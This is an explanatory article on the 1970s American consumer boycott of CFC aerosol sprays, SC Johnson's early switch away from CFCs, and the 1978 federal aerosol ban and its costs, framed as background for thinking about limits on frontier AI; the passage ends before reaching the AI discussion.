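# The 1970s aerosol boycott, DuPont's reversal on CFCs, and what they suggest for limits on frontier AI

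## What were CFCs, and why did spray cans become a public issue?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. For about sixty years, manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases would thin the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that screens out harmful ultraviolet light. American consumers began to avoid CFC sprays, and in 1978 US agencies banned most of them. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed further limits until 1986, then supported an international cap. Whether anything similar could happen with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the work of building stronger ones) depends a good deal on why it happened with CFCs.

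### The gases and the firms that sold them

Thomas Midgley of General Motors' Frigidaire division invented CFCs at the end of the 1920s to replace refrigerants that injured people, such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide. Ammonia is toxic and corrosive and can explode, and sulfur dioxide is even more toxic. CFCs do not burn, hardly react with anything, and are safe to breathe at concentrations far above the limit for ammonia. They were also fairly cheap to make.

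Spray cans came later. In *Fluorocarbons*, the Food and Drug Administration's environmental impact statement of February 1978, Hoffmann and Klauder trace them to government researchers who found that a pressurized refrigerant scattered insecticide as a fine mist. After low-pressure valves arrived in the 1950s, a mixture of CFC-11 and CFC-12 became the standard propellant. Inside the can, the CFC is a liquid mixed with the product. At the nozzle, the pressure drops and the CFC vaporizes suddenly, breaking the product into the tiny droplets that hair spray and antiperspirant depended on.

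By the early 1970s the gases had four main uses. The table lists each use's share of production, from the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975), and its share of emissions and release time, from Hoffmann and Klauder. The task force was a group of US agencies that studied the ozone question for five months. Both sets of figures cover all fluorocarbons, including some that are not CFCs. Most of the tenth of production not shown in the table went into making plastics.

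| Use | Share of US production, 1972 | Share of US emissions, 1973 | Delay before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray propellants | 50% | 62% | About six months |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 28% | 26% | Much longer: leaks, servicing, scrapping |
| Foam blowing | 7% | 5% | About six months for open-cell foam, much longer for closed-cell |
| Solvents, mainly for electronics | 5% | 6% | About six months |

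Few companies made CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont, which sold its CFCs under the name Freon, had more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. The Federal Task Force listed six American producers with a combined capacity of 1,195 million pounds a year, of which DuPont had 500 million, or about 42 percent. The two figures probably differ because of Union Carbide, which had 200 million pounds of capacity and stopped production in 1977, according to the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12*. Without Union Carbide, there were five producers, and DuPont had just over half of their capacity.

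DuPont produced CFCs but did not sell hair spray. Separate firms filled the cans, and a 1974 trade survey was sent to 268 American companies with filling lines. Marketers such as SC Johnson and Gillette put their brands on the product. Americans bought about three billion spray cans in 1973, and 50 to 60 percent of them used CFCs as the propellant. User industries, such as refrigerator makers, car companies and electronics plants, needed CFCs to run or make other products. Industry estimated that more than a million American jobs had some connection with fluorocarbons, including about 4,000 in producing them. These groups stood to lose different things. A marketer could change the propellant and keep its customers, but the CFC producer would lose the sale.

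### The ozone hypothesis

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, set out to learn where CFCs end up. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Molina and Rowland published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974.

1. CFCs survive in the lower atmosphere. They barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and the sunlight that gets down that far lacks the short wavelengths needed to break them. Molina and Rowland calculated lifetimes of 40 to 150 years.
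2. Over years, air currents carry the gases up into the stratosphere, which begins 8 to 16 kilometers above the ground.
3. There, mostly above 25 kilometers, strong ultraviolet light splits the molecules and frees chlorine atoms.
4. Each chlorine atom destroys ozone, comes out of the process unchanged, and starts again.

The cycle consists of two reactions. Ozone is O₃ and ordinary oxygen is O₂. Ultraviolet light keeps splitting both, so single oxygen atoms (O) are always present in the sunlit stratosphere.

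Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, these reactions turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen, leaving the chlorine free to react again. The cycle pauses when chlorine picks up hydrogen, usually from methane, and becomes hydrogen chloride, but another reaction can free it. The cycle ends permanently only when the chlorine drifts back down and leaves the air. A trace gas could matter because one chlorine atom can destroy hundreds of thousands of ozone molecules during its time in the stratosphere, according to Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who later led an ozone expedition to Antarctica, in the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021).

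Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the layer would settle at a lower average level rather than run out. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet wavelengths that no other gas in the air blocks significantly, including much of the UV-B band, which damages skin. Less ozone therefore means more UV-B at ground level.

The evidence that more UV-B would cause more cancer came largely from comparing skin cancer rates at different latitudes. The Federal Task Force reported that ultraviolet light caused skin cancer in laboratory animals, and that rates of the more common skin cancers doubled with every 8 to 11 degrees of latitude toward the equator. From this pattern, it estimated that each 1 percent loss of ozone would add 2,100 to 15,000 cases a year among light-skinned Americans, with a median of 6,000, to the existing 300,000 or so. About 1 percent of such cases were fatal. The link to UV-B was less certain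 for melanoma, which is much deadlier.

The task force said that no direct atmospheric measurement yet supported the theory. Its best estimate was that CFCs had already removed 0.5 to 1 percent of the ozone, and that releases at the 1972 rate would eventually remove about 7 percent. If cancers rise in proportion to ozone loss, the median estimate for a 7 percent loss is about 42,000 extra cases a year. But ozone varies by about a quarter between seasons, and over the northern hemisphere it had apparently risen by 5 to 10 percent between 1955 and 1970. Scientists could have attributed a fall to human activity only if it averaged 5 to 10 percent and lasted several years. An undiscovered process that removed chlorine, or a large natural source of it, could also have made the calculations wrong.

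Forecasts also differed on speed. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* cites a study by Michael McElroy of Harvard that predicted a 10 percent loss of ozone within 15 years if CFC use continued at the same pace. Solomon remembers an expected loss of a few percent in a hundred years. Both forecasts were for a gradual decline, nothing like the hole that British scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985.

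The uncertainty was hard to accept because the effects of CFC releases were delayed. The task force projected that ozone would keep falling for about a decade after all releases stopped, and that recovery would take a century or more. Waiting to measure a 5 percent loss before acting would therefore mean accepting a larger one.

### Why sprays came first

The *Nature* paper drew little notice for months. That autumn Molina and Rowland presented the work at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and, with help from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called for a boycott and a ban on cosmetic and convenience sprays that used CFCs. Stephen Andersen, who later co-chaired the technology panel of the Montreal Protocol, told the Future of Life Institute that the industry's attacks on the two chemists had made the study news. Andersen is a partisan witness. The demand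 was also easy to grasp, and a consumer boycott followed.

Sprays were also a sensible target because they were the largest use of CFCs and released them quickly. More than 90 percent of the propellant went into the air, typically within months of leaving the factory, while the CFC in a refrigerator could stay sealed in for years. Hair sprays, deodorants and other personal products were the main kind of spray. By Hoffmann and Klauder's figures, personal sprays used in the United States alone accounted for about a quarter of the world's fluorocarbon emissions in 1973.

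CFC sprays were also easy to do without. Deodorants had been sold for years in forms that needed no propellant. Hand pumps gave larger droplets and tired the finger, but the Federal Task Force quoted early estimates that pump products cost two-thirds to three-quarters as much as the same product in a CFC can. Propane and butane were cheap propellants, and about 85 percent of insecticide sprays already used such hydrocarbons. They were flammable, however, which the task force thought ruled them out for personal products. Nitrogen and carbon dioxide did not burn but gave a coarse, wet, cold spray.

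CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. DuPont told the task force that it knew of no suitable alternative for most uses of CFC-11 and CFC-12 as refrigerants. DuPont had an interest in saying so, but the older refrigerants were dangerous, and existing machines generally could not run on a different fluid. Sprays were also the easier place to start because federal agencies could already regulate cosmetics, pesticides and most household products, but in 1975 none had authority over car air conditioners or industrial cooling.

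### Two kinds of substitute

A pump bottle and a new refrigerant both replace a CFC, but they do very different things to a CFC producer's business.

A *chemical substitute* is a related compound, sold by the same producers, that can replace a CFC in similar equipment. The main families are HCFCs and HFCs. HCFCs contain some chlorine, but their hydrogen lets most of the gas break down in the lower atmosphere before it can reach the ozone layer. HFCs contain no chlorine, though they warm the climate. One HCFC, HCFC-22, already had about 30 percent of the refrigeration market in 1975, but it was unsuitable as a spray propellant, and car air conditioners would have needed substantial redesign to use it. DuPont told the Federal Task Force that it expected an entirely new compound to take up to ten years of work and cost $120 million to $150 million per major product.

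A *not-in-kind substitute* does the job of a CFC in a different way. Examples include pumps, stick deodorants, hydrocarbon propellants and water-based cleaning of circuit boards. These substitutes are often cheaper for the customer and usually earn the CFC producer nothing.

In the mid-1970s, most sprays had a substitute, but not one that DuPont could profit from. Shoppers had several replacements to choose from, while a DuPont spokesman, whom Maxwell and Briscoe quote, complained that the timetable for ending CFC sprays left the company "without a short-term replacement for aerosol products".

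The producers' own replacements were the smaller part of the solution. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, estimate that only 15 percent of the applications that once used ozone-depleting chemicals switched to other fluorinated compounds. Methods that don't use fluorinated compounds, better containment and giving up inessential products accounted for the other 85 percent. The estimate covers more chemicals than CFCs and describes 2017, decades after the companies had to decide what to do.

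### Timeline, 1974 to 1996

Hoffmann and Klauder record most of the events up to 1978, and Maxwell and Briscoe and Andersen and colleagues most of the later ones.

- **June 1974:** Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis.
- **November 1974:** The Natural Resources Defense Council petitions the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban CFC sprays.
- **June 1975:** The federal task force calls CFC releases a legitimate cause for concern.
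- **1975:** SC Johnson announces that it will stop using CFC propellants.
- **September 1976:** The National Academy of Sciences finds regulation almost certainly necessary but advises waiting up to two years.
- **October 1976:** US agencies announce that they will phase out non-essential CFC sprays anyway.
- **1978:** US agencies ban most CFC sprays, with exemptions for essential uses.
- **1980:** The Environmental Protection Agency proposes limits on other uses of CFCs.
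- **March 1985:** Countries agree on the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty without limits on CFCs.
- **May 1985:** The British Antarctic Survey reports the ozone hole.
- **September 1986:** DuPont comes out in favor of international limits.
- **September 1987:** Twenty-four nations and the European Commission sign the Montreal Protocol, which requires cuts in CFCs.
- **March 1988:** DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs.
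- **1990:** Governments meeting in London strengthen the Protocol to a complete phase-out by 2000.
- **July 1992:** The EPA's *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances* dates to this month the US rule limiting production and consumption.
- **November 1992:** Governments bring the phase-out forward to 1 January 1996, as *Chemical and Engineering News* reported in *Producers of CFC alternatives gear up for 1996 phaseout*.
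- **31 December 1995:** US production stops, according to Honeywell's *CFCs*.
- **1 January 1996:** The Protocol's deadline for developed countries takes effect.

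## How large was the consumer boycott, and what did it achieve?

American spray cans released about 40 percent less CFC in 1977 than in 1973, although the federal ban did not begin to take effect until October 1978. Up to half of that drop probably came from shoppers buying fewer cans. The rest came from marketers switching to other propellants, partly because their customers were worried, but also because the replacements were cheaper and a ban was coming.

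### A call to stop buying

The boycott that Molina and Rowland called for in autumn 1974 began with a badly run press conference. Andersen and colleagues quote their warning that a 10 percent loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States. That was above the federal task force's median, which works out at 60,000, but well within its range. In the Science History Institute's *Whatever Happened to the Ozone Hole?* (2018), Molina recalls that other scientists spoke first at the press conference, explaining the atmosphere and the measurements, and that almost all the reporters had left before he and Rowland got to their findings.

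The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which had helped the two chemists, concentrated on petitioning federal agencies. Its first petition, dated 20 November 1974, asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban sprays that used fluorocarbons. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, the petition cited a forecast that skin cancer would rise by 20 percent within 15 years. The commission refused the following summer because it could not tell whether the ozone hypothesis was correct. NRDC then petitioned the Food and Drug Administration, which also refused. No federal agency had proposed a ban before October 1976, so people who stopped buying CFC sprays before then did so without one.

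Television reached far more people than the petitions did. On 1 February 1975, about 43 million people watched an episode of the comedy *All in the Family* in which Mike tells his wife, Gloria, that he does not want to bring children into a world that is getting worse. He picks up her hair spray as evidence and explains that the gas in the can destroys ozone.

The boycott seems to have been less organized than the word suggests. The scientists made a public appeal, NRDC lobbied regulators, and a few places, including Oregon, passed their own bans, but otherwise the accounts describe households deciding for themselves. *How UCI saved the ozone layer* (Wilson and Vasich, 2023) reports that Rowland's wife, Joan, searched the house and threw out every spray can when she heard his results. Susan Solomon similarly recalled to Moritz, in *How The Ozone Hole Can Help Us Communicate Climate Change*,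 that people "were choosing not to use spray cans where they could".

Some shoppers may have given up sprays for reasons other than ozone. *Aerosol sprays*, a June 1975 report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, described an American group's concern about breathing in fine chemical droplets in small rooms such as bathrooms. The Consumer Product Safety Commission also received a petition asking for explosion-proof cans.

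### The industry's answer

In 1975, CFC producers paid for full-page newspaper advertisements that questioned the science. In its advertising, DuPont also pledged to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a health hazard. Andersen and colleagues say that companies worked behind the scenes to discourage federal funding for ozone research and to blacklist academics who spoke up about policy.

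Some of the attacks were personal. *Aerosol Age*, a trade journal, speculated that Rowland belonged to the KGB and wanted to destroy capitalism. The industry's leading scientific critic of the ozone warnings was Richard Scorer, a British professor of theoretical mechanics, who dismissed them as "pompous claptrap". The *Los Angeles Times* later called Scorer a "scientific hired gun".

Smaller firms had a more concrete complaint. In April 1975, the manager of Capitol Packaging in Sparks, which employed about 35 people and filled 14 million units, told the Nevada Legislature that a state ban on aerosol containers would put the company out of business. A can filler had fewer alternatives than a large brand, which could sell its deodorant as a stick.

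Sales fell despite the campaign. It may have kept some customers loyal, but the sales figures cannot show how many.

### How far did CFC use fall?

The figures people usually cite come from EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Aerosols released 511 million pounds of fluorocarbons in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a fall of about 41 percent.

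Nobody directly measured the second number, "about 300 million." Hoffmann and Klauder explain that CFC manufacturers had reported a 40 percent drop in propellant sales over three years. The estimate evidently comes from taking 40 percent off 511 million, which gives 307 million. It therefore rests on what the producers told the government while it was preparing to ban the product, when they had some reason to show that sales were already falling without a ban.

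Production figures confirm a sharp drop in 1975, though they cover refrigeration, foam and other uses as well as sprays. According to Hoffmann and Klauder, world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell by about 15 percent that year, mainly because American production fell by about 20 percent. *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future, attributes the decrease to "adverse publicity" and places all of it in the United States. These figures are not quite consistent. A 20 percent cut by a country with half of the market would lower the world total by only 10 percent, so either the American drop was larger or other countries cut back too.

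In a United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) table of producers' returns, world production of CFC-11 fell from 815 million pounds in 1974 to 692 million in 1975, rose to 749 million in 1976, and slipped to 707 million in 1977. We would expect a partial rebound in 1976 if the recession had caused some of the 1975 fall, but growth outside the United States could also explain it.

### Did spray sales fall by half?

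Sales of spray cans as a whole fell by less than the commonly claimed half. The best figures are in Roberts's *Aerosols and Alternatives* (1983), a doctoral thesis that SC Johnson's British subsidiary sponsored. Roberts collected trade associations' figures and filled the gaps with company estimates. Americans used an average of 12.6 cans per person per year in 1970–75 and 9.7 in 1975–80, a fall of 23 percent. Dan Minogue, a packaging consultant who had worked for a large valve maker, put the loss at one-third, according to Healthcare Packaging's *A fresh take on aerosols*.

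The figure of "half" is closer to the truth for the products that Molina and Rowland had singled out. Hair sprays and personal products, such as deodorants, made up 48 percent of American cans in 1970, 42 percent in 1976 and 33 percent in 1980. Multiplying these shares by Roberts's averages gives about six such cans per person in the early 1970s and between 3.2 and 4.1 in the later period, a fall of between a third and a half. The 3.2 figure uses the 1980 share, so it includes the effect of the ban. By the same method, use of all other sprays fell by 14 percent at most.

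Some of this decline began before anyone worried about CFCs. American can production peaked in 1972, and Roberts dates the strong decline in hair and personal sprays from 1973, the year before the *Nature* paper. The ozone warning therefore can't account for the whole drop between the early and late 1970s.

Shoppers also avoided some cans that contained no CFCs. Time's *Son of Aerosol*, written while the federal ban was pending, reported that only about a third of American spray cans still used fluorocarbons but that the controversy had hurt sales of all kinds. Before warning labels appeared in 1977, most customers had no easy way to tell a CFC can from a hydrocarbon one. Twenty-six years after the ban, Minogue said that many American consumers still believed sprays contained CFCs.

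### Fewer cans, or different gas in them?

CFC sales fall when a shopper gives up hair spray, when a shopper buys a pump bottle instead, and when a marketer replaces the CFC with butane. The 41 percent figure counts all three together. Sales of aerosol cans provide two rough ways to separate the effect of the marketer's change of gas from that of the shoppers' choices.

One estimate starts from the number of cans. Americans bought about three billion in 1973, and by Roberts's figures production averaged about 2.27 billion a year in 1975–80, roughly a quarter less. If the missing cans would have held an average amount of CFC, they would account for about 125 million of the 211 million pounds, and changes of propellant would account for the other 86 million.

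The other way is to count only CFC cans. In 1973, between 50 and 60 percent of aerosol cans, or about 1.65 billion, used CFCs. If one-third of the later total of 2.27 billion cans used them, as *Time* reported, the number had fallen to about 0.75 billion. The general fall in aerosol sales explains about 0.4 billion of that 0.9 billion drop, and switches to other propellants explain about 0.5 billion.

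Neither calculation is precise. The 1975–80 average includes time after the ban, and a can of antiperspirant held more CFC than cans of many other products. But in both, the drop in the number of cans and the change in propellants mattered about equally.

It is harder to separate people who switched to pumps and roll-ons from those who gave up the product altogether, because both reduced the number of aerosol cans. Some customers also switched without meaning to boycott anything, because the manufacturer had moved their usual product into a pump. *Time* reported that Gillette and other manufacturers had begun doing this because they expected the ban. Hoffmann and Klauder credit part of the fall in CFC use to an intensive industry advertising campaign for other kinds of dispenser in 1977.

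### SC Johnson breaks ranks

The best-known change of propellant came early, in June 1975, the month the federal task force reported. On 17 June, Sam Johnson, head of SC Johnson, announced that the company had removed all fluorocarbons from its production lines with immediate effect. The firm made household products such as Pledge furniture polish and Glade air freshener, and was the fifth largest American maker of aerosol sprays, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

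SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, the company's own account, describes full-page advertisements explaining the decision. The one in *The New York Times* announced a new label reading "Contains no freon or other fluorocarbons claimed to harm the ozone layer." By naming Freon, SC Johnson was advertising directly against DuPont. The word "claimed" was cautious, and Johnson said only that the company's scientists thought the hypothesis might be right.

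SC Johnson's account does not give the number of its products that still contained CFCs, but the share was probably small. The company could announce the change as already complete, which suggests little was left to convert. Roberts notes that SC Johnson and others had patented hydrocarbon propellants for polishes and air fresheners in the 1950s. Household sprays of all brands produced only 6 percent of American propellant emissions in 1973, so the direct effect of the change on the ozone layer can't have been large.

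The change took longer abroad. Nearly three months later, The Press's *Aerosol changes* (1975) reported that the New Zealand business was removing CFCs from all but one of its aerosols and reformulating the last.

The decision lost SC Johnson some business. The company left the British antiperspirant market, where it was the leader, and stopped selling aerosols in several countries where it had no alternative ready. Some of those countries' rules required CFCs, according to a company release on CSRwire. But propane and isobutane were among the cheapest gases available, and the company says it eventually saved millions of dollars. It has not published the value of the business it gave up, so the net result is unknown.

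Rivals were furious. Sam Johnson used to tell a story about another chief executive who stood up in a meeting and shouted that Johnson was going to "ruin" the whole industry. Their anger was understandable, because producers were telling the public that the evidence was too weak to act on while a well-known brand was acting on it and advertising its polish on that basis.

Mennen (which Andersen and colleagues spell "Menon") and Gillette followed. Their move mattered more for the atmosphere, because hair and underarm products produced 75 percent of propellant emissions. Both firms promoted alternatives and advertised against CFCs. Andersen and colleagues say this was so successful that almost every American company had switched before the 1978 ban, but that must be an exaggeration if sprays still released about 300 million pounds in 1977.

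### Recession, price and the coming ban

The American economy was in recession from late 1973 until March 1975, and hair spray is easy to cut from a household budget. Roberts found that people in countries with higher wages used more sprays, which suggests that income matters. The recession probably deepened the fall in 1975. But it cannot explain why sales stayed low after the economy recovered, or why hair and personal sprays did so much worse than other kinds.

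Price better explains the marketers' behavior. CPSC found that products without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less. But hydrocarbons had been cheap for years, and hair spray makers had kept using CFCs. The ozone controversy gave them a new reason to accept the alternatives' drawbacks.

The effects of customer pressure are difficult to separate from those of expected regulation. The federal task force had said in June 1975 that restrictions could reasonably take effect by January 1978. From then on, any marketer planning a new product had to assume that CFCs might soon be illegal in it. A firm that changed propellant in 1977 may have been responding to its customers, the agencies or both, and public worry had helped push the agencies to act.

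### Sales in other countries

Most European firms went on using CFCs in their sprays, according to Andersen and colleagues, so the frequent description of Europe as the place where nothing changed is roughly right for the propellant. It is only partly right for the number of cans. The table gives Roberts's estimates of cans used per person per year, with the percentage changes calculated from them.

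| Country | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.6 | 9.7 | −23% |
| Canada | 7.3 | 5.9 | −19% |
| Sweden | 3.5 | 2.4 | −31% |
| Finland | 4.4 | 3.1 | −30% |
| Norway | 4.6 | 3.6 | −22% |
| Switzerland | 8.6 | 6.9 | −20% |
| France | 4.6 | 3.8 | −17% |
| Netherlands | 5.8 | 5.2 | −10% |
| West Germany | 6.4 | 6.6 | +3% |
| United Kingdom | 6.7 | 9.6 | +43% |
| Italy | 2.9 | 4.3 | +48% |

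Finland may be the most useful evidence that consumers can cut their use of a product by a large amount without a ban. Sales of hair and personal sprays there grew quickly until 1974 and then fell even faster. Finland was not among the countries that Hoffmann and Klauder listed in February 1978 as restricting CFC sprays or planning to. Canadian sales also began to fall in 1974, well before Canada announced restrictions.

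Britain also went through a severe recession in the mid-1970s, yet its people bought many more sprays, so hard times alone did not make people give them up. But most of the increase came from household products. British sales of personal sprays fell rapidly after 1976, and Roberts thought the ozone hypothesis had probably hurt hair sprays there too.

The comparison also weakens the case for price as the main cause, since European marketers could buy hydrocarbons too and most did not switch. The United States had both worried customers and a government preparing to act, and the large European countries lacked that combination. Because the two occurred together, the comparison with Europe cannot establish which of them moved American marketers.

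### How much was due to consumers?

The clearest evidence for the boycott comes from 1975, when American CFC production fell by about a fifth. No federal agency had yet proposed a ban, and SC Johnson was the only large marketer known to have changed its propellants. Besides the boycott and the recession, little could explain a fall that large.

From 1973 to 1977, the drop in can sales accounts for between 95 million and 125 million of the 211 million pounds. That range is an upper limit on what shoppers did directly, because it also includes the effects of the decline that began before 1974, the recession, and the pumps that marketers introduced on their own initiative. Consumers also deserve some credit for the rest, because marketers feared losing them, but nobody can say how much.

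The entire American reduction came to about 12 percent of 1973 world fluorocarbon emissions, which were 1,730 million pounds. The part that came from fewer spray cans was at most 7 percent of world emissions. Andersen and colleagues say that growth in other uses of ozone-depleting chemicals soon offset the lost spray sales.

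## How did the 1978 aerosol ban come about, and what did it cost industry?

US agencies banned most CFC sprays in March 1978, eighteen months after the National Academy of Sciences had advised them to wait for better data. The ban was expected to cost far less than industry's warnings had implied, and the firms that sold sprays could switch to cheaper propellants. The five companies that made CFCs bore the lasting losses. In 1985 the American market for the two main CFCs was still more than 40 percent smaller than American output had been in 1974.

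### Oregon acts and Washington waits

In June 1975, Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays, according to NJIT. Legislators in a dozen states introduced bills to regulate CFCs, and New York required a label on sprays that contained them, Maxwell and Briscoe report. A company that sold the same deodorant nationwide now had to consider rules that differed by state, which was probably one more reason to give up CFCs everywhere.

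The federal government was slower. Congress held its first hearings in December 1974, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) turned down NRDC's petition the following summer. The commission had been treating spray cans as a hazard to the person holding them, and The Press reported that it would instead order the industry to plan safer valves that were harder to point the wrong way.

The federal task force was more worried than the commission but also put off the decision, recommending restrictions if a National Academy of Sciences study confirmed its assessment.

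### Acting before the science was settled

The Academy's September 1976 report supported the ozone hypothesis but suggested delaying regulation by up to two years, partly because scientists expected to make new measurements of the stratosphere in that time. The agencies announced a phase-out the next month anyway.

In practice, regulators came close to following the Academy's timetable. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained in its final rule, copied in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)* (2024), that the first prohibition would take effect in October 1978, just after the two years ran out. The FDA also promised to delay or withdraw the rule if new research justified it. Companies could therefore prepare for the ban while the scientists did their work, which spared the public a longer wait.

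The new results strengthened the case for a ban. Chemists found that a reaction between two other trace gases in the stratosphere ran much faster than they had believed, which made chlorine more destructive in the models. By late 1977, the best estimates of eventual ozone loss at 1975 emission rates ranged from about 10 to 17 percent, above the Academy's 1976 figures. But such a large revision also gave reason to doubt the models. In an update that December, the Academy said that nobody could tell how many more such upheavals to expect.

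Opponents of the ban cited that uncertainty. One large fluorocarbon manufacturer asked the FDA to delay the final rule until June 1978. The American Chemical Society complained that no earlier regulation had relied on an unverified scientific projection and called this one "a very dangerous precedent". The FDA replied that the law did not require it to wait until people were injured, and that nobody knew when the remaining questions would be answered.

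Someone also suggested taxing CFC sprays. The FDA doubted that a tax would reduce sales enough, and Congress would have had to pass one. The FDA also objected in principle, because a tax would let people willing to pay for a spray decide how much risk everyone else had to bear.

### Three agencies, two bans

No single agency had authority over every spray can, so the government combined three laws.

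| Agency | Law | Products | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Cosmetics, drugs, foods and medical devices | Banned CFC propellants |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Toxic Substances Control Act | Most other sprays, including household and industrial ones | Banned CFC propellants |
| CPSC | Consumer Product Safety Act | Household cleaners, air fresheners and similar products | Required warning labels |

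The FDA regulated about 85 percent of the products that used CFC propellants, according to the CPSC's May 1977 announcement of the proposed ban. The FDA's rule made any drug in a CFC-propelled can adulterated or misbranded, and so illegal to sell, unless the agency had listed that use as essential.

By then, CPSC had granted the petition it had earlier refused, finding that CFC propellants appeared to present an unreasonable risk and that no safety standard could adequately protect the public. It also said in that decision that it might drop its own proceedings if EPA acted soon enough, and it later left the ban on household sprays to EPA.

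EPA could act because Congress had passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976. Within two years, EPA used the act, which DuPont had helped to shape, to take away DuPont's largest market for CFCs. Irving Shapiro, DuPont's chairman, thought that fighting every environmental bill was a losing strategy, and had told a senior vice-president to work with Congress and EPA on drafts. Maxwell and Briscoe quote his view that the act turned out much better than it would have if industry had simply fought it.

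### The terms of the ban

The agencies started with the chemical companies and worked down to the shops:

1. **15 October 1978:** Producers had to stop making CFCs for use in most sprays.
2. **15 December 1978:** Companies had to stop filling cans with CFC propellant.
3. **15 April 1979:** Companies could no longer ship the finished products between states.

Shops could sell their existing stock. The first step applied to only five companies, which EPA named as Allied Chemical, DuPont, Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical, Pennwalt and Racon. Starting with the hundreds of firms that filled or sold cans would have been much harder.

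The ban exempted asthma inhalers, contraceptive foams, some insecticides, aircraft maintenance products, sprays for cleaning electrical equipment, and agents that release plastic from molds. To win an exemption from the FDA, a company essentially had to show that no other method was technically feasible, that the product provided a substantial benefit people could not get without CFCs, and that it released little gas.

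The FDA applied this test strictly. It exempted an inhaler for migraine because patients who are vomiting can't easily keep a tablet down. One manufacturer submitted a survey of nurses who preferred its instant shampoo for hospital patients, but the FDA turned it down because a pump could deliver the same starch. It also refused a surgical scrub, an antiseptic lubricant for food machinery and a cortisone spray. These products were useful, but their makers had not shown that CFCs were necessary.

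The ban defined a propellant as a gas that pushes some other material out of a can, so it did not cover products that consisted entirely of CFC. Companies could also keep using CFCs in sprays as solvents or active ingredients, as EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) notes. EPA did not ban CFC-powered noise horns and plastic party streamers until 1993.

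These gaps were small. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) credits the ban with cutting the use of CFCs in American sprays by about 95 percent. The total drop was about that large, but the ban caused only part of it, since emissions from sprays had already fallen by about 41 percent between 1973 and 1977. On those figures, the ban and the last switches companies made in anticipation of it removed a little over half of the original amount.

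### What replaced the CFCs

Marketers could replace CFCs with hydrocarbons, carbon dioxide or pumps. According to the FDA, most sprays on the market already had a version without CFCs by March 1978.

A plant that had handled only non-flammable CFCs had to convert its filling lines before it could use hydrocarbons safely. The FDA expected fillers affiliated with cosmetics companies to do this fairly easily, but thought that independent fillers, many of them small and dependent on a few products, might not be able to raise the money. The agency accepted that some would close and was not convinced that a longer phase-out would save them.

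Pumps avoided the fire risk, but there were not enough of them. Commenters told the FDA that manufacturers could make about 300 million pumps a year and perhaps double their output each year. The ban would affect roughly 0.8 to 1.2 billion spray cans a year, between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion that Americans bought. Pumps could therefore replace at most about three in eight of the affected cans at first. The FDA suggested selling refills, so that one pump could serve two or three bottles of hair spray.

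Because products without CFCs were 8 to 19 cents cheaper, EPA estimated that the ban might save consumers $58 million to $240 million a year. Multiplying the price difference by the number of affected cans gives nearly the same range, $64 million to $228 million. EPA therefore seems to have assumed that almost every buyer of a CFC spray would switch to a cheaper product. That assumption was optimistic, because some people disliked the alternatives and others could not find a pump.

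A chemical manufacturer objected that companies would keep their prices up to recover the cost of converting. The FDA thought the cosmetics business had too many competitors for that. It added that if companies kept the savings, consumers would gain less but industry would lose less, so the overall cost would be about the same.

### Industry's warnings and the agencies' estimates

In 1975, a DuPont spokesman said that the industries directly connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. EPA and the FDA expected far smaller losses from a spray ban. EPA expected the aerosol industry to lose between $169 million and $267 million a year for four years, or 2 to 3 percent of DuPont's annual figure. The FDA expected about 1,700 job losses over an 18-month phase-out, less than 1 percent of the jobs DuPont cited, and thought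 that work on other kinds of packaging would offset some of them.

DuPont counted everything that had some connection with CFCs, including refrigeration, which the ban did not cover, while the agencies estimated the change that the ban would cause. So even if DuPont's total was accurate, it was almost no help in estimating the cost of removing CFCs from hair spray.

The agencies' figures were also forecasts, and a chemical manufacturer complained that the FDA had not properly counted jobs in the chemical and marketing industries. The FDA answered that those companies could move their workers to other products, so most of the losses would fall on can makers, valve makers and fillers. Later production figures fit a modest loss better than a collapse. By Roberts's figures, American production averaged about 2.27 billion aerosol cans a year in 1975–80, not far below the 2.4 billion sold annually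 when the agencies proposed the ban. But that average includes years before the ban and does not show how many small fillers closed.

### Who gained and who lost?

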